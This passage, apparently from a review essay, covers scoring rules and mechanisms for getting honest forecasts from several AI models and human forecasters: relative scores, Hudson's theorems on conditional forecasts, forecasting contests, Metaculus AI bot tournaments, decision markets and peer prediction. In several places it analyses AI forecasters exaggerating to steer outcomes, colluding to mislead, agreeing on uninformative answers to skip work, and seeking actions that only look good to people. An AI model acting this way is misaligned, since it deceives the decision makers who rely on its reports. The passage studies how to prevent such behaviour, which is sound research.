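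Using more forecasters reduces the danger, as long as each acts alone. If one of n forecasters moves its forecast by d, the average shifts by only d/n, and that forecaster's expected relative score becomes (2k/n − 1)d². With ten forecasters, a small move raises its expected relative score only if the slope k is above 5. Hudson's original arrangement is a more reliable remedy. The decision maker publishes one forecaster's report and lets the others respond to it in secret.

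### Influence that costs the forecaster almost nothing

Even in that arrangement, the relative score only makes the forecaster indifferent to influencing the outcome, without giving it a reason to avoid doing so. The penalty depends on how wrong the published forecast turns out to be, so it is very small if almost every forecast nearly fulfils itself.

Suppose investors respond more strongly than in the funding example, so that f(p) = 0.6 + 0.9(p − 0.6). The only fixed point is still 0.6. If A reports 1, the company's chance of raising money rises to 96%, and A's relative score is −0.0016. A lone forecaster would have cut its expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.04 with the same report, so the relative score removes a large incentive to exaggerate. However, a penalty of 0.0016 is only a tiny incentive to be accurate, so a model with even a slight interest in the company's success, or one whose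 training left it slightly imprecise, could still report 1.

When there are several fixed points, a forecaster can move from one to another without lowering its score. Whether the bank suffers a run may therefore depend on chance details of the model's training or on which forecast the model happened to consider first.

A disaster can be a fixed point if nobody is able to prevent it, or if people's attempts to protect themselves make it more likely. In a bank run, for example, each depositor who tries to avoid a loss adds to the danger. Disasters that people can prevent, such as a flood that engineers can stop, are probably rarely fixed points, because people who read the forecast try to prevent the disaster, and the forecast then turns out wrong.

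Sometimes, as in the social distancing example, there is no fixed point. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast above 70% therefore lowers the true risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or below leaves it at 90%. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy does best by reporting exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care.

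Adding a second forecaster doesn't help the patients. With a forecast of 70%, A is off by 20 percentage points, and its relative score under the Brier rule is −0.04. Any forecast high enough to save the patients would be off by at least 50 points and score below −0.25. The hospital should instead ask for the risk both with and without extra care.

### Why a prize for the best score works differently

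Many forecasting contests give a prize to whoever has the highest total score. As with relative scores, one contestant's gain is another's loss, but the size of the winner's lead doesn't matter. Such a prize changes what a forecaster should report, even about events it cannot influence.

If two forecasters, A and B, both know that an event has a probability of 0.6 and both report 0.6, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If A reports anything higher, it beats B whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. B can respond by reporting an even higher probability, and neither has reason to stop until both report 1. Under a relative score, A would lose 0.16 on average by reporting 1 while B reported 0.6.

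When forecasts can change the outcome, this exaggeration also changes how likely the event is. Suppose the two forecasters compete for such a prize in the original funding example, and the decision maker publishes the average of their forecasts. Both still end up reporting 1, and the company's chance of raising money becomes 80%, as it did with a lone forecaster.

Lichtendahl and Winkler's *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) adds that even a perfect forecaster may have no chance of winning, for instance if one rival reports 0 and another reports 1, since one of them will get a perfect score. The paper proposes a different way to award a single prize, under which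 honest reporting is the best strategy and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows.

Contestants do behave strategically. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), a later version of the paper, quotes the winner of a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. He used a model of each game and "a model of what the competitors are likely to submit" to adjust his own entry.

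Such tricks can still help a forecaster when a contest covers many events, though organisers often assume otherwise. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* for contests where one forecaster is far better than the rest. In their model, each event is a biased coin. One forecaster knows which way each coin is biased, and the others believe the odds are even. If the favoured side comes up 90% of the time and there are at least 32 coins, the expert does better by reporting a 70% chance for each favoured side than by reporting anything close to 90%.

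This happens because the expert only needs to stay ahead of its rivals. Against rivals who report 0.5 throughout, an expert who reports 90% falls behind once the unlikely side comes up in more than 30% of the tosses. An expert who reports 70% stays ahead until that share passes 40%. Shares that high are rare when the true rate is 10%, so the advantage of reporting 70% is small. But it has no downside for the expert, because the prize doesn't depend on the average score, which is all that falls.

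Monroe and colleagues also find that two competing forecasters will report nearly what they believe if they are well matched and each is sufficiently unsure what the other will report. The researchers expect exaggeration to return with more than two strong contestants, because each must beat the best of the others. They conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins if there are enough events. If so, a contest could find the best forecaster while collecting distorted forecasts from everyone.

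Training several models on relative scores rewards honest reports, but then keeping only the top scorer works like a prize and favours models whose reports make them likely to come first.

### The peer score in AI forecasting tournaments

Metaculus scores forecasters against each other with a peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. This is the formula at the start of this section, with the log rule as s. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so peer scores on them range from −691 to +691. An older Metaculus measure, the relative score, instead compares a forecaster with the median of the other forecasts.

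Metaculus values the peer score because it adjusts for how hard each question is. On a hard question everyone's log score is low, and the subtraction removes the part they share. The same subtraction also removes the incentive to influence the outcome, though Metaculus uses it to compare skill.

In its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, Metaculus compared 173 bots on 297 questions and ranked them by the sum of their spot peer scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set moment. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points a question. On questions with a fixed list of answers, that average means it gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability a typical rival did. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A bot's forecast is unlikely to change either outcome, so the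 tournament offers little evidence about influence, but it does show that an organiser can score many AI systems against each other.

Because the ranking used the sum of scores rather than the average, a bot from FutureSearch that answered only 51 questions came 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five. Metaculus gives zero for a skipped question, so a forecaster that expects to do worse than the others on a question can expect a higher total if it skips it. A decision maker who needs every forecast would have to forbid skipping.

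According to the *Scores FAQ*, each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of its total peer score, and a forecaster with a negative total receives nothing. In Metaculus' results for an earlier AI tournament, the leader's total of 4,020 was about 47% higher than the runner-up's 2,737, but its prize of $9,658 was more than twice the runner-up's $4,477.

Metaculus squares the totals to encourage people to forecast early and on every question, and considers the method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. Squaring does reward risk-taking somewhat, by an amount that depends on the forecaster's total. Suppose a forecaster can add a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower its total by 50 points. The gamble raises the expected square as much as 0.3 extra points would if the forecaster has 4,000 points, and as much as about 12 extra points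 would if it has 100. Those 12 points may well be more than the forecaster expects to lose by forecasting less accurately.

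## Deciding on conditional forecasts from several forecasters

The intensive care unit in the earlier example can expect a false answer if it asks only one forecaster for a patient's risk of death with and without extra care. The true risks are 20% with the care and 90% without it, so an honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16 if the unit gives the care and 0.09 if it doesn't. As Hudson points out, the forecaster does best by claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90%. The unit then withholds the care and never learns that the claim was false.

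A second forecaster removes the incentive to make this claim if the unit uses relative scores and acts on the more favourable report for each action. If A claims that the risk with the care is 95% and B reports the true risk of 20%, the unit gives the care. A's forecast is off by 75 percentage points and B's is exact, so A's expected relative score is −0.56.

### Hudson's main theorem

The theorem covers a decision maker who asks two or more forecasters what would happen under each of a finite list of actions. It assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action and that the decision maker can rank any two probability distributions over the outcomes. The decision maker takes the action with the most favourable single report and gives each forecaster its relative score on that action. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would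 have chosen if it had known the true probabilities, and every forecaster is honest about that action. Honesty about all the actions is always an equilibrium. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result for symmetric scoring rules therefore holds only for a lone forecaster.

The proof uses the earlier result that every forecaster's expected relative score is zero in equilibrium. So if a forecaster could raise its expected score above zero by changing its report, the reports are not in equilibrium.

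Suppose first that some report makes an action look better than the best action is. The decision maker then takes an action that at least one forecaster, say B, has overrated. Any other forecaster can tell the truth about this action without changing the choice, because B's report alone is enough to get it chosen. The truthful forecaster beats the average of its rivals and expects a score above zero, so the original reports cannot be an equilibrium.

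Now suppose that nobody overrates an action in this way, but B underrates the best one. If A reports the truth about the best action, A's report is the most favourable of all. The decision maker then takes that action and A beats B, so this is not an equilibrium either. In any equilibrium, therefore, every forecaster tells the truth about the best action, and the decision maker takes it.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. Under the log rule, a lone forecaster gains by reporting 0.2 for action 1, because the decision maker then takes action 2. If forecaster A tries this while forecaster B is honest, the decision maker believes B and takes action 1. A's expected log score is then −0.916, which is 0.223 lower than B's −0.693.

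If both forecasters report 0.2 for action 1, the decision maker takes action 2. Each forecaster then expects a log score of −0.562, which is better than either could get from an honest forecast of action 1, but their relative scores are zero. If either one instead honestly reports 0.5 for action 1, the decision maker takes action 1. That forecaster's expected relative score rises by 0.223, and the other's falls by the same amount.

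Exaggeration also fails, because if both forecasters report 0.6 for action 2, the decision maker takes it, and either forecaster can gain 0.253 by changing its report to the true 0.25.

B deters A from misreporting only because B knows what A is hiding. If B believed that action 1 succeeded 20% of the time, A could falsely report 20% too without being penalized.

### How wrong the other forecasts can be

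The theorem guarantees honest forecasts only for the action taken. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but they may still do so, within limits. If B's forecast for action 2 is inaccurate enough, A can report that action 2 is slightly better than action 1, get the decision maker to take it, and outscore B even though A's own report is also wrong.

In the example, A would have to report just over 0.5 for action 2. The true probability is 0.25, so this report would lower A's expected score by 0.131 under the log rule. B is safe from this move as long as its own error lowers its expected score by no more than that, so it can report anything from about 0.08 to 0.5. The Brier rule allows anything from 0 to 0.5. The range is narrower for actions that are closer to being the best. If action 2 had a true probability of 0.45, the Brier rule would allow only reports between 0.40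 and 0.50.

The range also narrows if one possible outcome is extremely good. A can then make an action attractive by slightly overstating that outcome's probability while describing everything else accurately, so even a modest error by B becomes worth exploiting.

### What to do when the reports conflict

In equilibrium the forecasters agree about the best action, so the decision maker never has to choose between them. Real forecasters will sometimes disagree, and the decision maker must still follow the rule it announced. Under the rule in the main theorem, it must act on the most favourable report and ignore the rest. If one forecaster mistakenly reports that a dangerous drug is safe, the hospital must give the drug even if nine others warn against it. Hudson concedes that a decision maker may be unwilling to throw away so much information.

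The decision maker can use every forecaster's report by averaging the reports on each action. Hudson proves that this works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, which requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this axiom.

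Averaging works with two forecasters because either can cancel the other's lie. Suppose A reports 0 for action 1 and the true 0.25 for action 2. If B honestly reports 0.5 and 0.25, both actions average 0.25. B can break the tie by reporting 0 for action 2 instead. This doesn't lower B's score, because the decision maker then takes action 1 and the forecast for action 2 isn't scored.

With three forecasters, one may be unable to change the decision alone. Suppose action 1 succeeds 90% of the time and action 2 succeeds 60% of the time, but all three forecasters report 0 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2. The decision maker averages the reports and takes action 2. A single dissenter can raise the average for action 1 to at most 0.33 and lower the average for action 2 to no less than 0.40, so the decision maker still takes action 2. These false reports are therefore an equilibrium under the Brier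 rule, and the chance of success is 30 percentage points lower than with action 1.

Two dissenters together could change the choice and profit from the third forecaster's error. A preprint by Hudson proves that averaging works with any number of forecasters if any group of them can change their reports together. This protection requires forecasters that can cooperate to expose a lie, which means they could also collude to mislead.

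The preprint also proposes leaving one randomly chosen forecaster out of the average with a small probability, which the published paper omits. In the three-forecaster example, this works under the Brier rule only if the decision maker leaves someone out more than about 7% of the time. To change the choice in rounds where someone is left out, a dissenter must give too low a forecast for action 2, and that error worsens its score in all the other rounds.

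The decision maker can instead pick one forecaster at random and take the action that this forecaster rates highest. Each forecaster then has some chance of determining the action alone, so the shared lie about action 1 is no longer an equilibrium. A dissenter that reports 0.9 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2 wins whenever the decision maker picks it, and loses nothing otherwise. In equilibrium all forecasters rate the same action highest, so the random pick doesn't affect the choice of action.

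None of these rules makes honesty strictly best for every action. Hudson's fourth rule does, by having the decision maker seek out disagreement. If the reports differ on any action, the decision maker takes one of the disputed actions. It takes the best action only if the reports agree on everything. If only one forecaster lies about an action, that action becomes disputed, so the decision maker can end up taking it and testing the lie. If all the forecasters tell the same lie, one of them can gain by telling the truth, which creates a dispute.

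This rule requires the forecasters to agree exactly. If two AI models differed in the third decimal place on every action, the decision maker would have to choose arbitrarily. It might even have to take an action to which one model gives a 0.990 probability of being fatal and the other 0.991. Small errors do much less harm under the first two rules, because the decision maker will usually still take an action close to the best.

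| Rule | When it works | Honesty about untaken actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the most favourable report | Two or more forecasters | No gain from lying | One overoptimistic forecaster can cause a bad choice |
| Average the reports | Two forecasters, or more if groups can deviate together; independence axiom | No gain from lying | A lie shared by three or more can persist |
| Believe one forecaster at random | Two or more forecasters | No gain from lying | One forecaster's error can decide the choice |
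| Seek disagreement | Two or more forecasters | Strictly best | Slight noise makes the choice arbitrary |

### Taking only acceptable actions at random

A decision maker may need honest forecasts for actions it doesn't take, for example to train another AI model that proposes actions. Chen and colleagues' method for a single forecaster gets these forecasts by giving every action, even a bad one, some chance of being chosen. With several forecasters and relative scores, Hudson shows that the decision maker can get them while choosing at random among only the actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. It also doesn't have to divide the scores by the probabilities of the actions, so it doesn't need to know those probabilities exactly.

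The decision maker still judges each action by its most favourable report. The draw must meet three conditions. First, a better report on an action must not exclude it from the draw. Second, a worse report on one action must not exclude another. Third, while an action remains excluded, changes in its reports must not affect the other actions' probabilities. In equilibrium, every forecaster is then honest about every action in the draw, and the decision maker gives each action the same probability as it would with full knowledge.

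Suppose the earlier example has a third action that succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise kills people. The decision maker takes the action with the highest reported success rate 98% of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the other actions with a reported success rate of at least 10%. If both forecasters report 5% for action 2, the decision maker never takes it. Either forecaster can then report the true 25%, which makes action 2 eligible again and earns that forecaster a Brier advantage of 0.04 on average when the decision maker takes it. The third action stays excluded, so nobody learns whether its true chance of success is 1% or 5%.

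The incentive for honesty about action 2 is weak because the decision maker takes it only 2% of the time, so the advantage of 0.04 averages 0.0008 per decision. The draw's safety also depends on the forecasters being at or near equilibrium. A single mistaken report of 30% for the third action would add that action to the draw.

### Searching a long list of actions

The diner in the earlier example needed 600 forecasts to choose among 20 restaurants with 30 dishes each. Hudson shows that with relative scores, the diner can find the best meal in O(log n) comparisons, where n is the number of actions. The diner splits the 600 meals in half and asks each forecaster how much he would enjoy his lunch if he continued the search within each half. He keeps the better half and repeats until one meal remains, which takes at most ten rounds.

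We can show that the forecasters answer honestly by working backward from the last round. Only two meals are left in that round, so by the main theorem the diner takes the better one. In the round before, the forecasters know this, so the forecast for each pair is the forecast for its better meal. The same reasoning applies back to the first round. It requires that the forecasters do not care which half survives, so the diner must pay relative scores with no added payment, which gives every later round an expected value of zero.

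A capable forecaster can reduce the search to one comparison, however many actions there are. The diner first asks it which meal he will end up choosing and rewards it for accuracy in the ordinary way. He then compares that meal with continuing the search among the other 599. The forecaster can be right only by naming the best meal, because if it names any other, the honest forecasts will lead him to continue searching.

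The diner reads far fewer forecasts this way, but the forecasters must still work out which of the 600 meals he would like best. An error in an early round can also eliminate the half that contains that meal.

### Whether another scoring rule could do the same

Conversely, Hudson proves that if a symmetric scoring rule can be combined with a decision rule to give these guarantees however the decision maker ranks the outcomes, it must be a relative score, apart from added payments that a forecaster can't affect. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

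The theorem requires a condition that is missing from the preprint. For any action the decision maker takes, each forecaster must do strictly best by reporting honestly about that action, whatever the other forecasters report, even if their reports are not an equilibrium. Hudson adds this condition in a forum post about the results, and the published paper includes it in the definition of the guarantee.

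Without the condition, other rules would qualify. A decision maker with two forecasters, A and B, could double their relative scores whenever either reports a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. Doubling never turns a loss into a gain, so the honest equilibria stay the same. But the rule can reward A for exaggerating when B makes a mistake. Suppose B reports 0.2 for an action with a true probability of 0.8. Under the Brier rule, A gains 0.36 by reporting the truth and about 0.70 by reporting 0.91, because the second score is doubled.

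### Giving two forecasters separate jobs

The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to schemes that reward good outcomes. When Hudson and Treutlein first presented their mechanism, Caspar Oesterheld objected that two forecasters with the same knowledge could do separate jobs. The first recommends an action, and the decision maker rewards it in proportion to the utility of the outcome. The second forecasts what will happen if the decision maker follows the recommendation, and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The decision maker always follows the recommendation, so the second forecaster cannot influence the choice.

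In the example where the probabilities are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, the first forecaster recommends action 1 and the second reports 0.5 for it. The decision maker gets the best action and an honest forecast of its outcome, just as under relative scores. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a single adviser can be given strict incentives to reveal only the best action and its expected utility, so it could not reliably provide an honest forecast as well when there are three or more outcomes.

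Separate jobs also work when the forecasters have different beliefs, because neither payment depends on the other's report. If the second forecaster believes that action 1 has a 70% chance of success, it reports 70%, whatever the first believes. Each report reflects only what its author knows, but the second forecaster could see the first one's estimate of the expected utility before answering, which would combine some of their knowledge. The opposite order is riskier, because if the first relied on the second's forecasts to choose a recommendation, the second could mislead it into recommending an action that is easy to predict.

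Hudson replied that paying by utility requires the decision maker to specify what it values. If people could do that properly, they could train an AI system to pursue those values directly and wouldn't need forecasts. Oesterheld answered that the decision maker only has to judge the actual outcome, after it occurs. Under relative scores, it must compare whole probability distributions, most of them for actions it will never take. In realistic decisions these distributions are enormous, and Oesterheld worries that forecasters would search for actions whose distributions only look good to a person.

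Hudson thinks it is safer for people to choose an action after seeing the predicted distribution of outcomes for each one, because a utility function written in advance may overlook something terrible. But Oesterheld pointed out that people can also do this with a single adviser, by asking for the distribution under each action, choosing an action, and rewarding the adviser according to how good the actual outcome is.

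Oesterheld accepts that relative scores have the advantage of working for any consistent ranking of distributions. For example, a government might refuse every policy with more than a 1% risk of disaster and choose the most profitable of the rest. A payment proportional to utility cannot reproduce this cut-off, because raising the risk from 0.9% to 1.1% lowers the expected payment exactly as much as raising it from 0.1% to 0.3%. Oesterheld thinks this matters little, since he finds expected utility a much more plausible goal. Chen and colleagues also show that a single expert's recommendation is enough for a broad class of preferences.

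The more important advantage of relative scores is probably that, unlike rewards based on utility, they give no forecaster a stake in how the decision maker judges the result. With a very capable AI model, that stake could be a greater danger than unequal knowledge. Unequal knowledge is the more likely problem when the models are weaker and have different training data, and giving the forecasters separate jobs handles it better.

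Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, combine many forecasters' knowledge by dividing the work differently. One adviser receives a share of the decision maker's profit and reveals its private evidence about an action. The other forecasters earn accuracy scores for predicting that evidence, so their payments don't depend on which action the decision maker takes.

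In the simulations, each piece of evidence is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action is good and 1/3 if it is bad. If good and bad actions are equally common, a forecaster with favourable evidence should report a 5/9 chance that the adviser's evidence is also favourable. The decision maker can infer the forecasters' own evidence from these reports. The method requires separate pieces of evidence of the same kind, and an adviser that does not take part in the forecasting or collude with the forecasters.

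### Conditional prediction markets

Hudson's mechanism resembles Hanson's decision markets. Two forecasters scored relative to each other are like two traders, one who sets prices and one who bets against those prices. The main difference is that the organiser of a decision market usually pays for the traders' information by rewarding them for improving on an earlier forecast. That reward is why the trader in the hiring example gained by lying about developer B.

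When forecasters are scored relative to each other, each competes against a rival that knows the same probabilities, so neither action offers an easy gain. Removing the subsidy from a market has a similar effect but leaves human traders with little reason to take part.

A market can keep its subsidy if every action has some chance of being taken. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that traders then expect the same payments as in a separate, ordinary prediction market for each action. They don't need to know how the decision maker sets the probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero.

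Conditional prices can mislead the decision maker even when they reflect what traders believe. They show what traders expect if the decision maker takes an action, which may differ from what the action would cause. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, compares these prices to health statistics. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, partly because they tend to be richer and thinner, so their death rate doesn't show what taking vitamin D would do.

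In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, arises when new information appears after the market has set its prices and then influences the decision. Suppose a company's new product has either a 90% or a 10% chance of success, and traders know only that the two are equally likely. The board will find out which is true before it decides, and will launch the product only if the chance is 90%. The correct price conditional on a launch is then 0.9, although a launch today would have only a 50% chance of success. *Decision Selection Bias* gives a similar case, in which traders estimate a company's value if the board keeps its chief executive and if it dismisses him.

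According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, Hanson's usual remedy is to let the market make the decision, or to let the decision makers trade in it so that prices reflect what they know. He has also suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market approves, to better estimate what happens without them. One reader objected that this works only if the bets are conditional on the decision being random.

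Hudson's theorem avoids the bias by assuming that the forecasters already know the true probability for each action and that the decision depends only on their reports. An institution that uses the mechanism should therefore decide as soon as the forecasts arrive, or ask for new ones if it learns something before deciding. The bias can also return if the forecasters know different things, because the chosen action then reveals something about what the other forecasters reported.

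## Paying for a match with other reports instead of the outcome

Every score so far compares a forecast with what happened. That doesn't work if nobody will ever know what happened, or if the answer comes too late for the payment to matter. Few experts today would care about a payment that depends on how many people pandemics kill over the next century. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for reports that nobody can check, and also describes cases in which the event itself would wipe out the payment. An employee who will get a bonus for accuracy next quarter earns the most by reporting that the firm cannot go bankrupt, because a bankrupt firm pays no bonuses. Lehmann notes that experts are in the same position when a government asks them about a global catastrophe.

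Sometimes the outcome is easy to observe, but the report affects it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate. If the university paid her whenever her rating matched the committee's decision, she could always earn the payment by rating the candidate badly. They propose comparing her report with another person's instead. Such methods are called peer prediction, and the other person's report is called the reference report.

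Peer prediction gives a weaker guarantee than an ordinary scoring rule, because honesty is a forecaster's best choice only if the reference report is honest too. When the organiser instead scores a forecaster on an outcome the forecaster can't influence, honesty is best whatever anyone else does. Lehmann therefore advises against these methods wherever the organiser can check reports, even if only a few. For example, a funder that wants honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate could repeat one study chosen at random and score only the forecast for that study.

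### Turning a report into a forecast of another report

The simplest scheme pays people for giving the same answer as someone else. It fails when the other person is likely to give one particular answer, whatever the person being paid has seen. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has had a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If the organiser pays her only for a match, she does best to report a good experience.

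Miller and colleagues have the organiser turn each report into a forecast of the reference report and score that forecast with a strictly proper rule. A report of a good experience becomes a 71% forecast that the next buyer will report a good one, and a report of a bad experience becomes a 54% forecast. A buyer who had a bad experience also puts the chance at 54%, so she expects a better score from telling the truth (−0.69 under the log rule) than from lying (−0.75). She doesn't need to do this calculation herself, as long as she trusts the organiser to do it.

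Suppose two AI models assess a company that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each model reads a different set of documents, and each set independently points to the right answer 80% of the time. Call a favourable finding h and an unfavourable one l. If one model finds h, the chance that the other has also found h is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The organiser therefore treats a report of h as a 68% forecast that the other model will report h, and a report of l as a 32% forecast of the same event.

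| What the models do | Expected log score of a model that finds h |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | −0.627 |
| It reports l and the other model is honest | −0.898 |
| Both always report h | −0.386 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, because a model that lies to an honest partner expects to lose 0.271. The organiser can make that loss arbitrarily large by scaling up all the payments. Miller and colleagues suggest doing this to compensate for the effort of careful work, or to outweigh a conflict of interest of known size, such as a reviewer's wish to be kind about a friend's restaurant.

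The organiser must know how common each kind of product is and how often each kind produces each report. It can estimate both from enough past ratings. A rater who knows something relevant that the organiser doesn't may distort her report to correct the organiser's calculation. For example, an economist on a mixed review panel may have a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. The organiser can address this by asking her for that information separately.

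Comparing each report with the next one creates a further problem when people report in sequence. The last person has no reference report, so they have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If their report is unreliable, the person before them also loses the incentive to be truthful, and the problem can spread back to the first person. Miller and colleagues suggest keeping the last three reports secret until all three are in, then scoring them against each other in a ring.

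### When everyone gives the same answer

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. If both models always report h, each gets −0.386, which is more than it would get by reporting honestly, and neither has to read any documents. A model that switched to l alone would get −1.139, so neither has a reason to stop. Their reports then contain no information about the company.

With three or more raters, the organiser can subtract another rater's payment from each rater's own, so that all the payments add up to zero. Miller and colleagues propose this to balance the organiser's budget, but it also means that the raters can't all gain by agreeing on an answer. In the company example, always reporting h without reading anything would no longer pay more than honesty, since both would pay zero on average.

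If there are many similar questions, the organiser can reward honest reports more. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh propose rewarding agreement on the same question and subtracting an estimate of how often the raters would agree without assessing it. In a simple version for two models that assess many companies, a model earns 1 point if both give the same report on the same company. It loses 1 point if its report on one company matches the other model's report on a different company.

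Two honest models agree 68% of the time on the same company and 50% of the time on different ones, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If both always report h, they agree every time in both comparisons and earn 1 − 1 = 0. A model that ignores its documents while its partner is honest also earns zero, so the payment rewards reading the documents. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, in their mechanism, full effort followed by honest reports is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more.

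However, the models would still earn 0.18 in another equilibrium, where both swap h and l in every report. The method also needs a supply of comparable questions, which a decision maker facing a single unusual choice doesn't have. And it doesn't distinguish agreement about the company's soundness from agreement about some irrelevant feature that varies from company to company.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, works on a single question, and the organiser doesn't need to know how the answers arise. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser pays for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. This second payment is the log of the answer's actual share divided by the geometric mean of the predicted shares. The method works because people treat their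 own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a large group of models assesses the company, which is sound. Models that found h predict that 68% of the group will report h, and those that found l predict 32%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 58.5%, but 80% of the group report h, so that answer earns log(0.80/0.585) = 0.31. The answer l earns −0.62. Finding h doesn't prove that the company is sound, but if the others report honestly, a model that has found h has an expected payment of 0.13 for reporting h and −0.43 for reporting l.

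Lehmann finds only sparse and generally weak evidence that such methods make people more truthful, and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. One reason is that most are too complicated to explain to participants. A developer can train an AI model on a score without explaining it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) did this with peer prediction for language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

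### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

A decision maker usually wants a probability rather than a report of h or l. One way to adapt peer prediction is to score each forecast against another forecaster's forecast of the same event. But if neither forecaster sees the other's report, each has a reason to leave out information that the other lacks.

In the company example, a model that has found h estimates an 80% chance that the company is sound. It assigns a 68% chance to the other model having also found h and reporting 80%, and a 32% chance to the other model reporting 20%. The weighted average is 61%, so the first model does best by reporting 61%. If the other model had six independent documents instead of one, the first model would do best by reporting about 76%. The better informed the reference forecaster is, the less a model gains by reporting something other than its actual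 estimate.

The same thing happens in a game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish designed to label images, in which two players score when they type the same word. Lehmann imagines a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. The player is more likely to score by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) try to overcome this by recruiting forecasters with strong track records and dividing them into two teams that work independently. Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median forecast, for a prize inversely proportional to the squared distance from it. Suppose a forecaster finds an important article in an uncommon language, and each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. If that team has 50 members, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about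 0.5%. If team members share what they find, she can expect the other team's median to reflect the article, so she has good reason to use it in her own forecast.

Forecasters can still agree on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer, 500 million is the only equilibrium. The organiser therefore has to find at least one forecaster who will work hard regardless, and make sure the others know it.

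Karger and colleagues tested the idea in a randomised experiment. They divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups and gave them ten forecasting tasks. One group earned money for accuracy, and another for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The third had neither incentive. The first two groups were both more accurate than the third. The group that predicted superforecasters was slightly less accurate than the group paid for accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lehmann adds that these two groups spent as much time as each other on the questions and consulted as many sources.

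This test was easier than using the method in practice will be. As Lehmann points out, the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate team of experts, not those of another team like their own, and the researchers scored the experts on the actual outcomes. If participants assumed that these experts would be close to the truth, their own best guess at the truth was also their best guess at the experts' forecasts. Two teams scored only on how well they match each other have less reason to be honest.

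The second study did have two teams of highly accurate forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. The two teams gave fairly similar estimates for each policy, and the estimates varied widely between policies. Karger and colleagues consider the resulting ranking of policies sound even with hindsight. But nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy, so the study can't show that the estimates were accurate.

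Because the method needs no outcome, the organiser can ask about causes directly and avoid the decision selection bias of decision markets. A forecast of Covid-19 deaths conditional on a mask mandate may be high simply because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same. The organiser can score the answers even if no government ever imposes the mandate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, including long-range scenarios that nobody can score against outcomes.

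### Scoring early forecasts against a late one

Another way to get a well-informed reference report is to let the reference forecaster read everyone else's forecasts. In a self-resolving prediction market, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose, forecasters take turns. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what it knows and states a new probability. After every forecast, the organiser ends the market with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then serves as the reference report. If the final probability is r, a forecaster who moved the market from b to p receives

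r log(p/b) + (1 − r) log((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

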